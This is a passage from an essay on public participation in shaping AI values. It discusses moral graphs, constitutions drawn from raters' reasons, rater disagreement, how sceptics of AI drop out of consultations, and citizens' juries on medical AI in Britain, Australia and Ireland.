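Participants in the Collective Constitutional AI vote could accept or reject a principle but couldn't say that another one was better in a particular situation. A moral graph records that judgement. To build one, Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot turn people's answers into values cards and showed participants pairs of cards. They asked whether a person who moved from the first value to the second would have become wiser about the question at hand. Each "yes" strengthens an arrow from the first card to the second, and the values that the arrows lead to rank highest for that question.

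In a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including advice about abortion, 89% considered the final moral graph fair even if their own value wasn't ranked first. A moral graph can show that people who hold different values still agree on which is wiser, whereas a vote would record only their disagreement. But the method depends on a language model writing cards that people recognise as their own, and on people meaning roughly the same thing by "wiser".

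In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) collect raters' reasons as well as their choices. In one example, a user wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both of the model's answers politely asked what this meant, and the rater preferred the longer one, explaining that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might have concluded that the rater liked detail.

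The researchers use a language model to rewrite such reasons as general principles. Software groups similar principles, the language model summarises each group, and the researchers keep the summaries that best predict the raters' choices. They also use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI should behave. From those descriptions, they keep principles from the groups with the most similar wording. The constitution has ten principles, five from each source.

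The researchers showed this constitution to 51 people, next to one that a program had inferred from raters' choices alone. Forty-one personally preferred the first. But another 50 people, who judged the principles one at a time, saw little difference between the two sets. The only statistically significant difference was in fairness, and it favoured the principles inferred from choices.

Models trained on the two constitutions scored about the same on tests of knowledge and bias. The researchers also sent each model 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers. By their own coding, 11% of the answers from the model trained on the new constitution contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model.

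It's hard to attribute this preference to the raters' reasons, because only the new constitution also drew on PRISM. Many who preferred it mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which were much more common in PRISM than in the raters' reasons. The study shows that people liked the combination, but not what the reasons added. A constitution made from the reasons alone would be a fairer test. Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that stakeholders should discuss and approve before anyone uses them, which seems right, since nobody voted on these principles.

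### What ratings conceal

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the same PRISM descriptions and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted bare facts, some all sides of a question, and others sources or expert consensus. A few wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. *PRISM-X* (2026) similarly treats honesty, factual truth and admitting uncertainty as separate preferences. A principle such as "be truthful" would do well in a vote partly because people who understand it differently could all support it.

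People disagreed on some other subjects. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't, while the rest had mixed views. Many people also asked for one behaviour by default and another on request, a preference that raters can't express if they can only pick the better of two answers.

The percentages are approximate because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.49). The descriptions were also short, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

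People's ratings may also conflict with what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Training on those choices would reward errors, even though people asked for truthfulness most often. Two cases can't show how common this is, but PRISM allows a larger comparison because participants rated the importance of eight qualities before they rated any answers (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026).

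Who does the rating also matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to gender-related prompts. Each person gave each answer five ratings, for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases.

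Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved slightly differently. For example, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

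How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference. All five methods they tried lowered toxicity compared with an untrained model, but by different amounts.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

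Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. This may be partly because it provides more training data, and the last method did badly at least partly because it left few answers to train on. But averaging, like using the majority's rating, leaves only one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all. The strength of the minority's objections therefore seems likely to carry useful information.

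Using a five-point rating scale also reduced toxicity about 22% more than a choice between two options. Training with direct preference optimisation had about eight times the effect on toxicity of training with GRPO, a newer method. Technical choices like these can change a model more than replacing one group of raters with another.

Ali and colleagues used another language model to score toxicity, and its scores agreed with expert judgements 85% of the time. A lower score means the model was less toxic by one standard, but it doesn't show that people who disagree with that standard got a model closer to what they wanted. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that including more perspectives makes models safer.

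### Minorities and the pluralist replies

A common objection is that choosing principles most people accept overrides minorities. Group-informed consensus only partly prevents this, because a minority can be hidden inside a larger opinion group. Suppose all 1,094 people in the two Polis groups had voted on a principle, and everyone in the smaller group had agreed with it. The principle would have entered the constitution even if about 190 people in the larger group had objected. Those 190 might all have been disabled people, or people with a history of mental illness. Huang and colleagues didn't break down the votes by demographic group, to protect privacy and avoid claiming to speak for anyone, so nobody can tell from the study whether this happened.

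The method excludes any statement that a whole opinion group objects to. For example, participants disagreed about whether an AI should prioritize the common good or individual liberty, so the constitution includes neither position. This prevents one side from imposing its view, but users will still ask the model questions on which the common good and individual liberty conflict. The model's developer and earlier training will then influence its answers more than the public does.

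Bell and colleagues try to protect smaller groups earlier in the process by grouping the PRISM statements so that each sizeable set of views gets a share of the candidate principles. But they then keep only the five most uniform, so a minority's principle can still drop out, though a longer constitution would make this less likely.

Pluralists reply that a model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Ali and colleagues summarise three proposals by Sorensen and colleagues (2024). A model could adopt a particular perspective on request, give each answer as often as people in a population would, or present several reasonable answers at once.

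These proposals work when the sleepless woman asks how societies should treat mental illness, because several reasonable answers are better than one. They don't work when she asks whether she needs a doctor. A model that adopts her perspective would agree that she has never felt better. A model that mirrors a population in which 60% would send her to a doctor would give her the wrong advice in 40% of conversations if the majority is right, and in 60% if it is wrong.

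A more promising idea, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention, is to let users personalise a model within limits that the community sets. One limit could be the threshold for sending someone to a doctor. But the community would still have to agree on the limits. Among the PRISM participants who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them, so some people would object to almost any limit.

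### Whether leading developers use public input

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that developers haven't yet applied pluralistic methods to widely available models. The only participatory constitution they found was by Huang and colleagues, who used it to train a model as an experiment. But public input has had some influence on products. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from that experiment, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026, it published a new and much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

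OpenAI compares the public's judgements with the Model Spec, a document it has already written to describe how its models should behave. For its collective alignment project, whose results it published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious requests. It then looked for places where their rankings differed from what the Model Spec implied. OpenAI reported that people largely agreed with the document. Where they didn't, it adopted some changes, postponed others and declined the rest.

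This is a cheaper way to use public input than writing a constitution from scratch, and it produces a list of disagreements that outsiders can discuss. But people who only rank answers have little chance to raise subjects the prompts leave out. Staff at both companies also decide which suggestions to accept, so the public can advise but not overrule them.

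## Including people who distrust AI

Organisers of a consultation about AI can learn only from people who agree to take part, and people who distrust AI often have a reason to decline. Sometimes the organisers' selection criteria exclude them. The team that trained a language model on publicly chosen principles invited only people who had recently read and talked about generative AI, which probably excluded many who avoid the subject because they dislike it. The diary study of misaligned answers excluded researchers who had never been willing to use a language model.

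### Why people distrust AI

Suppose four people throw away a letter inviting them to the jury on the health app, each for a different reason. An organiser who wanted all four to come would have to offer each of them something different. A retired engineer doubts that software can tell mania from a good mood. A bus driver thinks it probably can, but expects the company to sell her data. A student wants nothing to do with such systems because the police arrested his cousin after a faulty computer match. A nurse who works on the telephone line thinks people in distress should talk to a person, and that she will lose her job to the app.

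The engineer's doubt is the easiest to settle with evidence. Mazza, Morita and Wallace (2024), in *The Shape of Agency*, interviewed five health researchers about software for analysing texts such as interviews and social media posts. Four questioned whether a machine could do this without understanding the context, and one called automatic coding "very, very bizarre". People with this kind of doubt may be right, and they need to see how the system did on cases like theirs, including where it failed, and to try it themselves.

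Good test results for an AI system won't reassure people who don't believe whoever publishes them. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) distinguishes Americans' anxiety about AI itself from their loss of confidence in the governments and companies that manage it. People who have lost that confidence would want someone other than the company to run a citizens' jury on the system's values, and they would want promises that an outsider can enforce.

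Distrust like the student's comes from how others have treated his family or group. Wang, Epps and colleagues worked with American practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who try to repair harm without relying on punishment. Their paper, *AI for Abolition?*, attributes distrust of AI in marginalised communities partly to harm it has already done, such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, mostly of Black people. The researchers' own employer may also be a source of distrust. An interviewee in *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) said that researchers always work "in the wake of" whatever their university has done to a community. Putting that right would take longer than a weekend, because organisers would have to acknowledge what happened, spend time with the community and let it help choose the questions. People whom psychiatric services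 have treated badly may distrust a mental health app for similar reasons.

The nurse has a moral and an economic objection. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) describes queer artists who refuse to use generative AI because developers trained it on people's work without consent and because it takes jobs from other artists. One felt guilty for once using a chatbot to explain a technical concept. The novice artists in *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) also complained that generated images lack originality and are too easy to make. A more accurate model would not resolve any of these objections. People who hold them need a process that can reject the AI system, or at least change the terms on consent, pay and jobs.

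Something that reassures one sceptic can alarm another. Mazza and colleagues' participants feared either that the software would be too weak to be useful or that it would be good enough to replace them. If the organisers showed that the health app catches nearly every emergency, the engineer might be reassured, but the nurse would have more reason to worry about her job.

In *When Discourse Stalls*, van der Maden, van der Burg and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic stopsigns" for phrases that end a discussion before anyone has examined the issue. Their examples include "AI is unreliable" and "all GenAI infringes IP", as well as "AI is just a tool", which enthusiasts use to the same effect. The label suits slogans, but an organiser who applies it to an artist who has thought about consent for years and still says no is using it to avoid listening to her.

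It is hard to say how common each kind of distrust is. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people who matched the German adult population in age, gender, region and education. On separate scales, their average score was 4.58 for how risky they thought AI was for society and 3.76 for how beneficial they thought it was. Rose writes that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to regulate AI. None of these figures measures distrust directly, since someone can worry about AI in election campaigns, want it regulated and still rely on a health app. An organiser would learn more by asking people whether they expect the app to work, whether they trust those who run it, and whether they think clinics should use it at all.

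### How sceptics drop out of a sample

Suppose 40% of a region's population distrusts AI, and the health service sends out 10,000 invitations. If 2% of the 4,000 invitees who distrust AI accept, and 6% of the other 6,000 do, people who distrust AI make up 80 of the 440 volunteers, or 18%.

More generally, if d is the share of the population that distrusts AI, r their acceptance rate and s the acceptance rate of everyone else, their share of the volunteers is

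d × r / (d × r + (1 − d) × s)

Only the ratio of r to s affects this share. A reminder that doubles both rates would bring in twice as many volunteers, and 18% of them would still distrust AI.

A jury of 24 picked at random from these volunteers would have four or five members who distrust AI, while a representative jury would have nine or ten. If the jurors talked in groups of six, about 30% of the groups would have nobody who distrusts AI, compared with about 5% if the jury matched the population. People in those groups could easily conclude that nobody reasonable objects to the app.

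Demographic quotas may do very little about this, even when distrust is related to education. In the next table, half the region's adults have a degree, and distrust is much more common among those without one.

| | Invited | Distrust AI | Volunteers who distrust AI | Other volunteers | Share of volunteers who distrust AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 5,000 | 30% | 30 | 210 | 12.5% |
| Non-graduates | 5,000 | 50% | 50 | 150 | 25.0% |
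| Everyone | 10,000 | 40% | 80 | 360 | 18.2% |

If the organisers give graduates and non-graduates 12 of the 24 seats each, the expected share of jurors who distrust AI rises only from 18.2% to 18.75%. The quota ensures enough non-graduates, but within each group, people who distrust AI are still less likely to take part.

In a poll, organisers can instead give more weight to the answers of the sceptics who took part. Each volunteer who distrusts AI would count about 2.2 times (40% divided by 18.2%), and each of the others about 0.73 times. The 40% has to come from a survey that sceptics were willing to answer. The organisers also have to assume that the sceptics who volunteered think like those who didn't. Suppose half of the 80 sceptics who volunteered, 80% of those who declined and 10% of everyone else want clinics to reject the app. The poll would show 17% against the app before weighting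 and 26% after, while the true figure is 38%. Weighting also doesn't help in a discussion, because it can't add the arguments that the missing sceptics would have made.

The acceptance rates here are invented, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found something that could produce a gap like this. They showed each person six tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as summarising what people said. They described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as done by an AI and the other three as done by humans. After each task, they asked how interested the person would be in taking part in the deliberation.

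Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task. This effect is modest, about 15% of a standard deviation, and it varied between people. Each extra point on the scale of perceived AI risk widened the gap by 0.13 points, while people who saw great benefits in AI were, if anything, more interested when an AI was involved. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that this divide doesn't follow familiar ones such as education, which is another problem for demographic quotas.

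The experiment measured what people said about an imaginary session, and far fewer people would turn up to a real one. It also varied who ran the deliberation, so it doesn't show whether sceptics would avoid a human-run jury about AI. But it does give organisers a reason to choose their tools carefully. Respondents were especially put off by AI that summarises arguments or adds up opinions, which is the help that organisers of large deliberations most want from it. They minded AI fact-checking much less.

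The participants who preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators don't contradict this finding, because they had used the system and people deciding whether to answer an invitation usually haven't.

### An exhibit without artists, and an empty room

Some organisers leave sceptics out deliberately. At a workshop that van der Maden and colleagues held for design researchers, some attendees presented an "AI art" exhibit they had planned for a museum. They had consulted visitors and the museum's digital specialists. One of the hosts asked about the artists whose work was in the training data, and why no artists or non-digital staff had taken part. The presenters replied that they had expected such people to resist the use of AI.

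Visitors reportedly enjoyed the exhibit, but that has no bearing on whether the museum should have asked the artists for permission. The makers predicted an objection well enough to avoid it, so they could have found out the reasons for it. The account comes from the people who asked the awkward question and doesn't name the museum, so it can't show how often teams avoid objections this way. But the makers gave their reason openly, which shows how easily a team can do this without thinking that it is hiding anything.

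Low turnout is hard to interpret. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes a workshop for young people on AI in hiring. Ten people had registered, but only one was there at the starting time. Munarini waited, and within forty minutes three more arrived, two of whom hadn't registered. She dropped the plan for small groups and held one conversation with all four.

This may have had practical causes, and Munarini doesn't count it as a case of distrust. She couldn't pay participants. The workshop was a standalone event, while the others in the series were part of larger events and drew more people, including 14 AI practitioners at one of them. She also couldn't send reminders, because she had decided not to collect names or email addresses, partly for the sake of people who worry about their privacy or whom such technologies may already be profiling. That decision, meant to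 make sceptics comfortable, may therefore have reduced attendance. She suggests using calendar files or anonymous replies to remind people without identifying them.

Munarini concludes that diversity matters more than the number of people who attend. Four people with different backgrounds can have a better conversation than forty similar ones, and one of Munarini's four participants went on to help run the next workshop. But four people can't show which views are missing, and the eight or so who registered but didn't attend might have had the most to say about why those views were missing.

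### What organisers can do

The most direct remedy is to recruit people by their attitude to AI. In the example, the health service would ask about it on the reply form, then draw about ten of the 24 jurors from the 80 volunteers who distrust AI. After the museum episode, Van der Maden and colleagues similarly propose deliberately inviting artists, art critics and others who are likely to push back, but they don't report having tried it. The wording of the question would matter, since "Do you trust AI?" would put the engineer and the nurse in the same category. The angriest sceptics in the region may also have thrown the letter away, leaving only milder ones among the 80.

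Working through an organisation that people already trust might reach some of those who distrust AI. Kim and colleagues found that most recruitment in 37 AI projects went through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups. All five researchers they interviewed also relied heavily on personal contacts, though one warned that people who stay within their own circles keep talking to others with the same interests. Approaching strangers worked less well, and one interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without getting a single collaboration. Kim and colleagues recommend building relationships well before a project needs participants, for example by volunteering with local groups. This seems wise, but they present no figures on whether it brings in people who distrust AI, and they interviewed only researchers, not the communities.

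Wang and colleagues had an advantage most teams lack, because three of the four had taken part in transformative justice processes themselves. They interviewed nine practitioners and held a "dreaming session" with six of them to check their findings and ask what technology might do for them. They then derived criteria for judging language models' answers, such as whether an answer avoids words like "punishment" and "should", and whether it recognises when going to the police or a university office would do more harm. People with strong reasons to distrust AI had helped write a detailed standard for it, but the team had not yet tested any models against that standard.

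The practitioners mostly wanted help with paperwork, such as agendas, email templates and statistics for funders. Wang and colleagues stress that none of these uses would involve the AI dealing directly with the people in a conflict. However, the list also includes transcribing sessions and analysing their tone, and one practitioner imagined an AI that listens to a session and suggests questions. The people in those sessions would have an AI in the room, but they weren't among the nine participants. Intermediaries they trust can speak from long experience of the group, but that doesn't entitle them to consent for its members.

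An independent convenor might help people like the bus driver, who distrust the company more than the software. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. A convenor can be only partly independent, though. Stanford's lab runs its deliberative polls on AI with Meta as a partner in several of them. Rose, who worked at Meta when it set up that programme and now works at IBM, presents the programme as a model for others. He doesn't say whether Stanford's involvement made sceptics more willing to come. A cautious invitee would want to know who pays, who writes the question, and whether the sponsor can hold back a result it dislikes.

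Paying participants is only fair, since everyone else in the room is on a salary, and it lets people come who couldn't otherwise spare the time. Its effect on distrust is less clear. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees advised researchers to emphasise payment when they approach a group that doesn't know them, but also said that an unexpected offer of money can come across as "weird marketing research". The bus driver might view a payment from the health service more favourably than one from the company.

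Separate sessions let people speak without an expert or an employer listening. Munarini held separate workshops for AI practitioners and for young people. She recorded all of the practitioners' discussions but only the young people's final presentations, so that the young people could talk about personal experiences. She had no mixed session to compare these workshops with. Separating people by attitude could also create pressure to conform. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) is a study of people who make interactive museum displays. In 2023, nearly everything they said in public was against AI, and some younger members who were curious about it found no safe way to say so. Groups of sceptics therefore need private ballots, just as groups of enthusiasts do.

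Recording dissent takes very little effort. If the health service promises in the invitation to publish any minority statement unedited and to answer it, the nurse knows that her objections won't be lost if she is outvoted. A promise made after the vote could not affect who turns up.

Organisers could test which of these measures work by varying real invitations, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did with imaginary ones. Suppose the health service randomly assigns 10,000 people to two equal groups, sends one group an ordinary letter and the other a letter that also promises payment and a minority statement, and asks everyone who accepts about their attitude to AI. If 2,000 people in each group distrust AI, and the promises raise their acceptance rate from 2% to 3%, 60 of them will accept instead of 40. That difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance. The health service has to send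 the letters anyway, so the experiment would cost almost nothing extra.

### Question Zero

If the jury may discuss only how to use the app, none of these measures will satisfy someone who thinks it shouldn't exist. Munarini's workshop included the question of whether it is necessary to use an AI system in the given context at all. She calls this "Question Zero", a term from a 2024 commentary by Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum on Swedish AI policy. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) mentions a toolkit for early discussions of whether, and under what conditions, a public-sector AI system should go ahead.

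Munarini raised the question in a ten-minute introduction and then made it part of an exercise. Participants worked on an invented hiring system and wrote down what particular people should do at each stage, from deciding why to use AI at all to choosing a candidate. The examples she gives are nearly all about how to hire well, such as offering the same interview in different formats, and none is a suggestion that the company do without the system. That may be because the participants saw no need to reject it, or because an exercise about improving a system leads people to improve it. Because the company was fictional, participants couldn't find out whether rejecting the system would have had any effect.

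The introduction also covered hype, bias and companies that use ethics to look good, and gave a more hopeful example of a chatbot designed by a South African civil society group. This is useful background, but a facilitator can lead people towards "no" as well as "yes". A fair version of Question Zero compares the app with something specific, such as two more nurses on the telephone line for the same money. Otherwise one side compares the app with an ideal service and the other compares it with no service.

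Question Zero is most useful before anyone has signed a contract. Once the health service has paid for the app, rejecting it means admitting to having wasted money, and the people who would have to admit this are often running the consultation. But there is less to examine early on, and the engineer can't judge an app that nobody has built. It would therefore make sense to ask the question twice, first about the idea and again when there are test results, with stopping a real option both times.

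### When a change of mind is learning

Sceptics sometimes become more favourable to AI after participating. After their interviews, Mazza and colleagues showed the same five researchers a prototype they had drawn, 16 pages of pictures of a program that suggests diagrams, lets the user edit them and explains how it reached its results. Mazza and colleagues report that three participants who had been reluctant to work with AI were "much more open" to it afterwards, although earlier in the paper they describe only two as reluctant to delegate tasks to it. The study is weak evidence that co-design changes attitudes, because it had few participants and no comparison group, and the interviewers were asking about their own design. People who start out most negative also tend to give milder answers the second time, whatever happens in between.

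One participant had wanted to keep qualitative research from being "invaded by machines". While looking through the prototype, she found a type of diagram that suited her data better than the one she had been using, so she learned more about diagrams than about AI. Participants had also wanted to check and correct the computer's work, and the prototype offered explanations and editing tools. It is reasonable to drop an objection when someone changes the design to meet it.

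Mazza and colleagues also write that co-design reassured participants that the software wouldn't replace them. But the prototype, a set of drawings, is no evidence of that, because employers will decide how many researchers they need. Anyone who stopped worrying about her job because of it was persuaded without a good reason. The team recommends co-design partly as a way to get "buy-in" from sceptics, and Rose expects public involvement to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Organisers who want buy-in or adoption have little reason to notice when the reassurance is false.

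A change of mind looks like learning when it comes from accurate information that bears on the person's own reason for distrust. Test results could properly change the engineer's mind but not the nurse's, because she is worried about her job. If she leaves the jury feeling better about the app, someone should ask her why. If it was because the staff were friendly, her reason for distrust remains, since her job is still unprotected.

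Another good sign is that a process can make people more wary. In Stanford's forum on AI glasses, participants became more opposed to glasses that decide for themselves when to record, even though Meta, which sells AI glasses, was a partner. This suggests that the forum wasn't designed to win people over. But it took the glasses for granted, so it could show whether participants became stricter about the product, not whether they wanted it.

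Average trust can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten participants rate their trust in the app at 2 out of 7 and ten others at 6, for an average of 4. If five of the first ten leave before the second questionnaire and everyone else gives the same rating, the average rises to 4.7. Organisers should compare each person's answers before and after, publish how many ratings rose and how many fell, and try to find out why people left. An interviewer who had no part in the design could ask the same questions again a few months later.

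### Joining, staying out and saying no

Someone who opposes the app may reasonably wonder whether to join the jury. Kim et al. and Elmqvist et al. both discuss the criticism of "participation washing", in which a consultation benefits the designers at the participants' expense and manufactures consent for a decision that wasn't made democratically. Suppose the jury approves the app by 14 votes to 10. If the ten opponents had refused to take part, critics could have dismissed the jury as one-sided. Because they joined, the health service can truthfully say that it listened to all sides. If it was going to use the app regardless, the ten gave up several days to make that decision look better.

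Elmqvist and colleagues cite a review that found that most participatory AI projects inform or consult people without sharing control with them. Suspicion of such projects is therefore often justified, and declining an invitation to take part can be a considered judgement about the process.

The case for taking part is that the decision usually goes ahead anyway. The museum opened its exhibit without the artists, and it could have done the same if they had refused an invitation. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that nobody should treat AI as an inevitable force that communities must adapt to. They point to Scandinavian workers as a model because they influenced automation instead of simply resisting it.

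Those workers had strong unions, so employers had to take them seriously. Van der Maden and colleagues give the 2023 Hollywood strikes as a more recent example. The strikers objected less to AI itself than to its use for cutting costs, and the strikes led to agreements that protect workers from some of its harms. They refused to work before they negotiated, and their ability to walk away made the negotiations worth joining. A sceptic who wants influence should therefore probably look for allies before answering the letter.

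An artist who stops using chatbots has much less leverage, but influence may not be her aim. One artist in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* described using ChatGPT as "almost a type of betrayal to my values", and refusing lets her live by those values even if no company notices.

To give people a right to say no, and not just a chance to object, the health service would have to ask them while it could still cancel the app. It would have to say beforehand what would count as a no and who would be bound by it. It would also have to keep the telephone line open, since a patient who must choose between the app and no help isn't free to refuse, and make sure that staff don't lose shifts or promotions for objecting.

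Even then, an individual right covers only some of the people affected. The sleepless woman can delete the app, but the nurse can't opt out of a waiting room the app has filled. An artist also can't withdraw her drawings from a model already trained on them. People like the nurse and the artist need either a collective right to refuse or a chance to refuse much earlier.

A collective veto also harms some people. If the jury rejects the app, a patient in a remote village who would have used it at night loses it too, and she may never have had a vote. A refusal would be easier to defend if it came up for review after a year, or if opponents had to explain what people like her should do instead.

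Local refusal also has limits. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of money and scale that keep people out of training the largest models, and they concentrate on what others build on top of those models. A clinic that refuses the app still has no control over what went into the model behind it. People who object to how developers made that model may only be able to influence whether their own clinic uses it.

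## Patients and the public on medical AI

Health researchers were consulting patients long before clinics bought AI systems, a practice they call patient and public involvement. Patients and members of the public help run studies, for instance by suggesting research questions, criticising the design or saying which outcomes are worth measuring. British research funders describe it as research done "with" or "by" the public, rather than "to", "about" or "for" them.

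Consent and user testing both take an app's design as given. A consent form for a health app would ask a woman who has trouble sleeping whether the app may read her sleep data. In a user test, a researcher would watch whether she can find the button that turns warnings off. If she helped design the app, she could argue that it shouldn't read sleep data at all, or that it shouldn't have such a button. However, she can't consent on behalf of other patients, so the developers would still need to ask them for consent.

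People use the term "involvement" loosely. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, cite reviews that found little agreement on who "the public" is, what involvement means or what makes it successful. Under the heading "Patient or Public Contribution", they report testing a method for evaluating citizens' juries on a jury of 28 members of the public. The jurors supplied the data for that test, so their role was that of research subjects.

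Involvement panels and citizens' juries also recruit different people. A panel on stroke software needs people who have had strokes, while a jury's organisers usually want people with no special interest in the subject. The stroke survivors know more about how a late diagnosis affects someone's life, but the jurors can better represent everyone who pays for the service and may one day need it.

### Accuracy or an explanation

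Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two British citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury met for five days to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate.

The organisers advertised mainly on a job website and paid each juror £500. They chose 36 people from 451 applicants, balancing age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also selected for attitude, asking applicants how comfortable they were with fully automated decisions as systems improve. Of the 36 jurors, 23 (64%) were "not very" or "not at all" comfortable, the same share as in a national survey of 2,074 adults. So organisers can recruit a jury with a realistic share of doubters, though this question covered only doubts about automation,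 not distrust of the companies or hospitals behind it.

For each of four decisions, the jurors heard from witnesses, discussed the options in small groups and then voted anonymously for one of three systems. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted for each system.

| Decision | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
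|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job candidates | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders, given the risk of reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The reported votes show that the same jurors wanted different things from AI in different settings. All of these votes came after the discussion, so they don't indicate how many jurors changed their minds.

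In the stroke scenario, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and that patients don't usually get an explanation of a diagnosis now. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". For jobs, jurors doubted there was a single best candidate, so they saw less value in extra accuracy. They also thought feedback could help someone apply again. In criminal justice, they doubted a machine could judge something as complicated as reoffending, and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision based on biased data.

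These reasons depend more on what people can do with an explanation than on medicine itself. Someone having a stroke can't use an explanation in the next hour, but a rejected applicant can use one to improve the next application. Some jurors who wanted a partial explanation in the medical scenarios said it could help patients avoid a second stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney. Two high-stakes cases therefore don't show that patients never need explanations.

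The choice of witnesses may have contributed to the difference. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from anyone the systems would assess. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the options clear, not to match real products. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that a simple, explainable model is sometimes just as accurate, so it isn't always necessary to choose between accuracy and explainability.

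Doctors seem to feel differently. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, though nobody asked them to give up accuracy for it. Unlike patients, doctors may have to answer for a decision they can't explain, which gives them a reason to want explanations. The jurors asked who would be responsible if an unexplained diagnosis was wrong, but left the question open.

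### The Australian jury

*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a national jury held in March and April 2023. The organisers wrote to 6,000 randomly selected households and got 109 eligible replies, or 1.8%. Thirty people took part, and 28 of them attended the final three days in Sydney. The jurors were asked under which circumstances, "if any", Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, so they could answer "none".

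It didn't. Instead it made 15 recommendations, each of which needed the support of at least 24 jurors. They included:

- a national charter for AI in health care, managed by an independent body whose chair has no ties to the health system or to investors
- approval only for systems that perform at least as well as current practice
- guidelines on patients' rights, with the jurors' reasons mentioning the choice to refuse AI
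- compulsory monitoring and reporting of bad outcomes and misuse
- training for staff before they use a system, and a funded programme of public education

Thirteen of the 15 were unanimous, though unanimity was easier to reach because many were general. The demand for performance at least equal to current practice is more specific, and an outsider could check whether a product meets it, though someone has to choose the measure. A program that misses fewer cancers than radiologists do but recalls more healthy people is better than current practice on one measure and worse on another.

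Frost and colleagues' evaluation found that the share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and that support for AI in health care also rose. It is hard to tell how much of the added support came from learning. The four expert witnesses were colleagues of the organisers and co-authors of the paper on the jury, and nobody told the jurors who had chosen the evidence. However, one of the four spoke on harms, and the witnesses checked each other's presentations. Nearly a third of the jurors felt they hadn't had enough time. Three of the four evaluators had helped run the jury, so they deserve credit for publishing these weaknesses.

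The evaluation also found that few policymakers had taken part, and the official response was correspondingly limited. According to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*, the radiologists' professional college promised to respond publicly to the recommendations. The same page lists as results a 12-member consumer panel on AI and an invitation for Carter to join a New South Wales government taskforce to help carry out the recommendations. Sullivan and Pointon (2024) argue in their editorial, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, that the jury's value depends on timely implementation and continuing public input.

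### The Irish jury and human oversight

Ireland's jury had a clearer route to government. IPPOSI, a platform of patients' organisations, brought together 24 people from September to December 2024 (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). Their 12 weeks of work led to 25 recommendations (Saintraint, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*, 2025).

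The jurors wanted AI always to work alongside humans. They supported early use of low-risk, supervised tools to ease pressure on health care, according to Medical Independent's *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (2025). RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare* reports that they also wanted an independent regulator and a commissioner for AI in health care, and wrote an open letter to two ministers about this.

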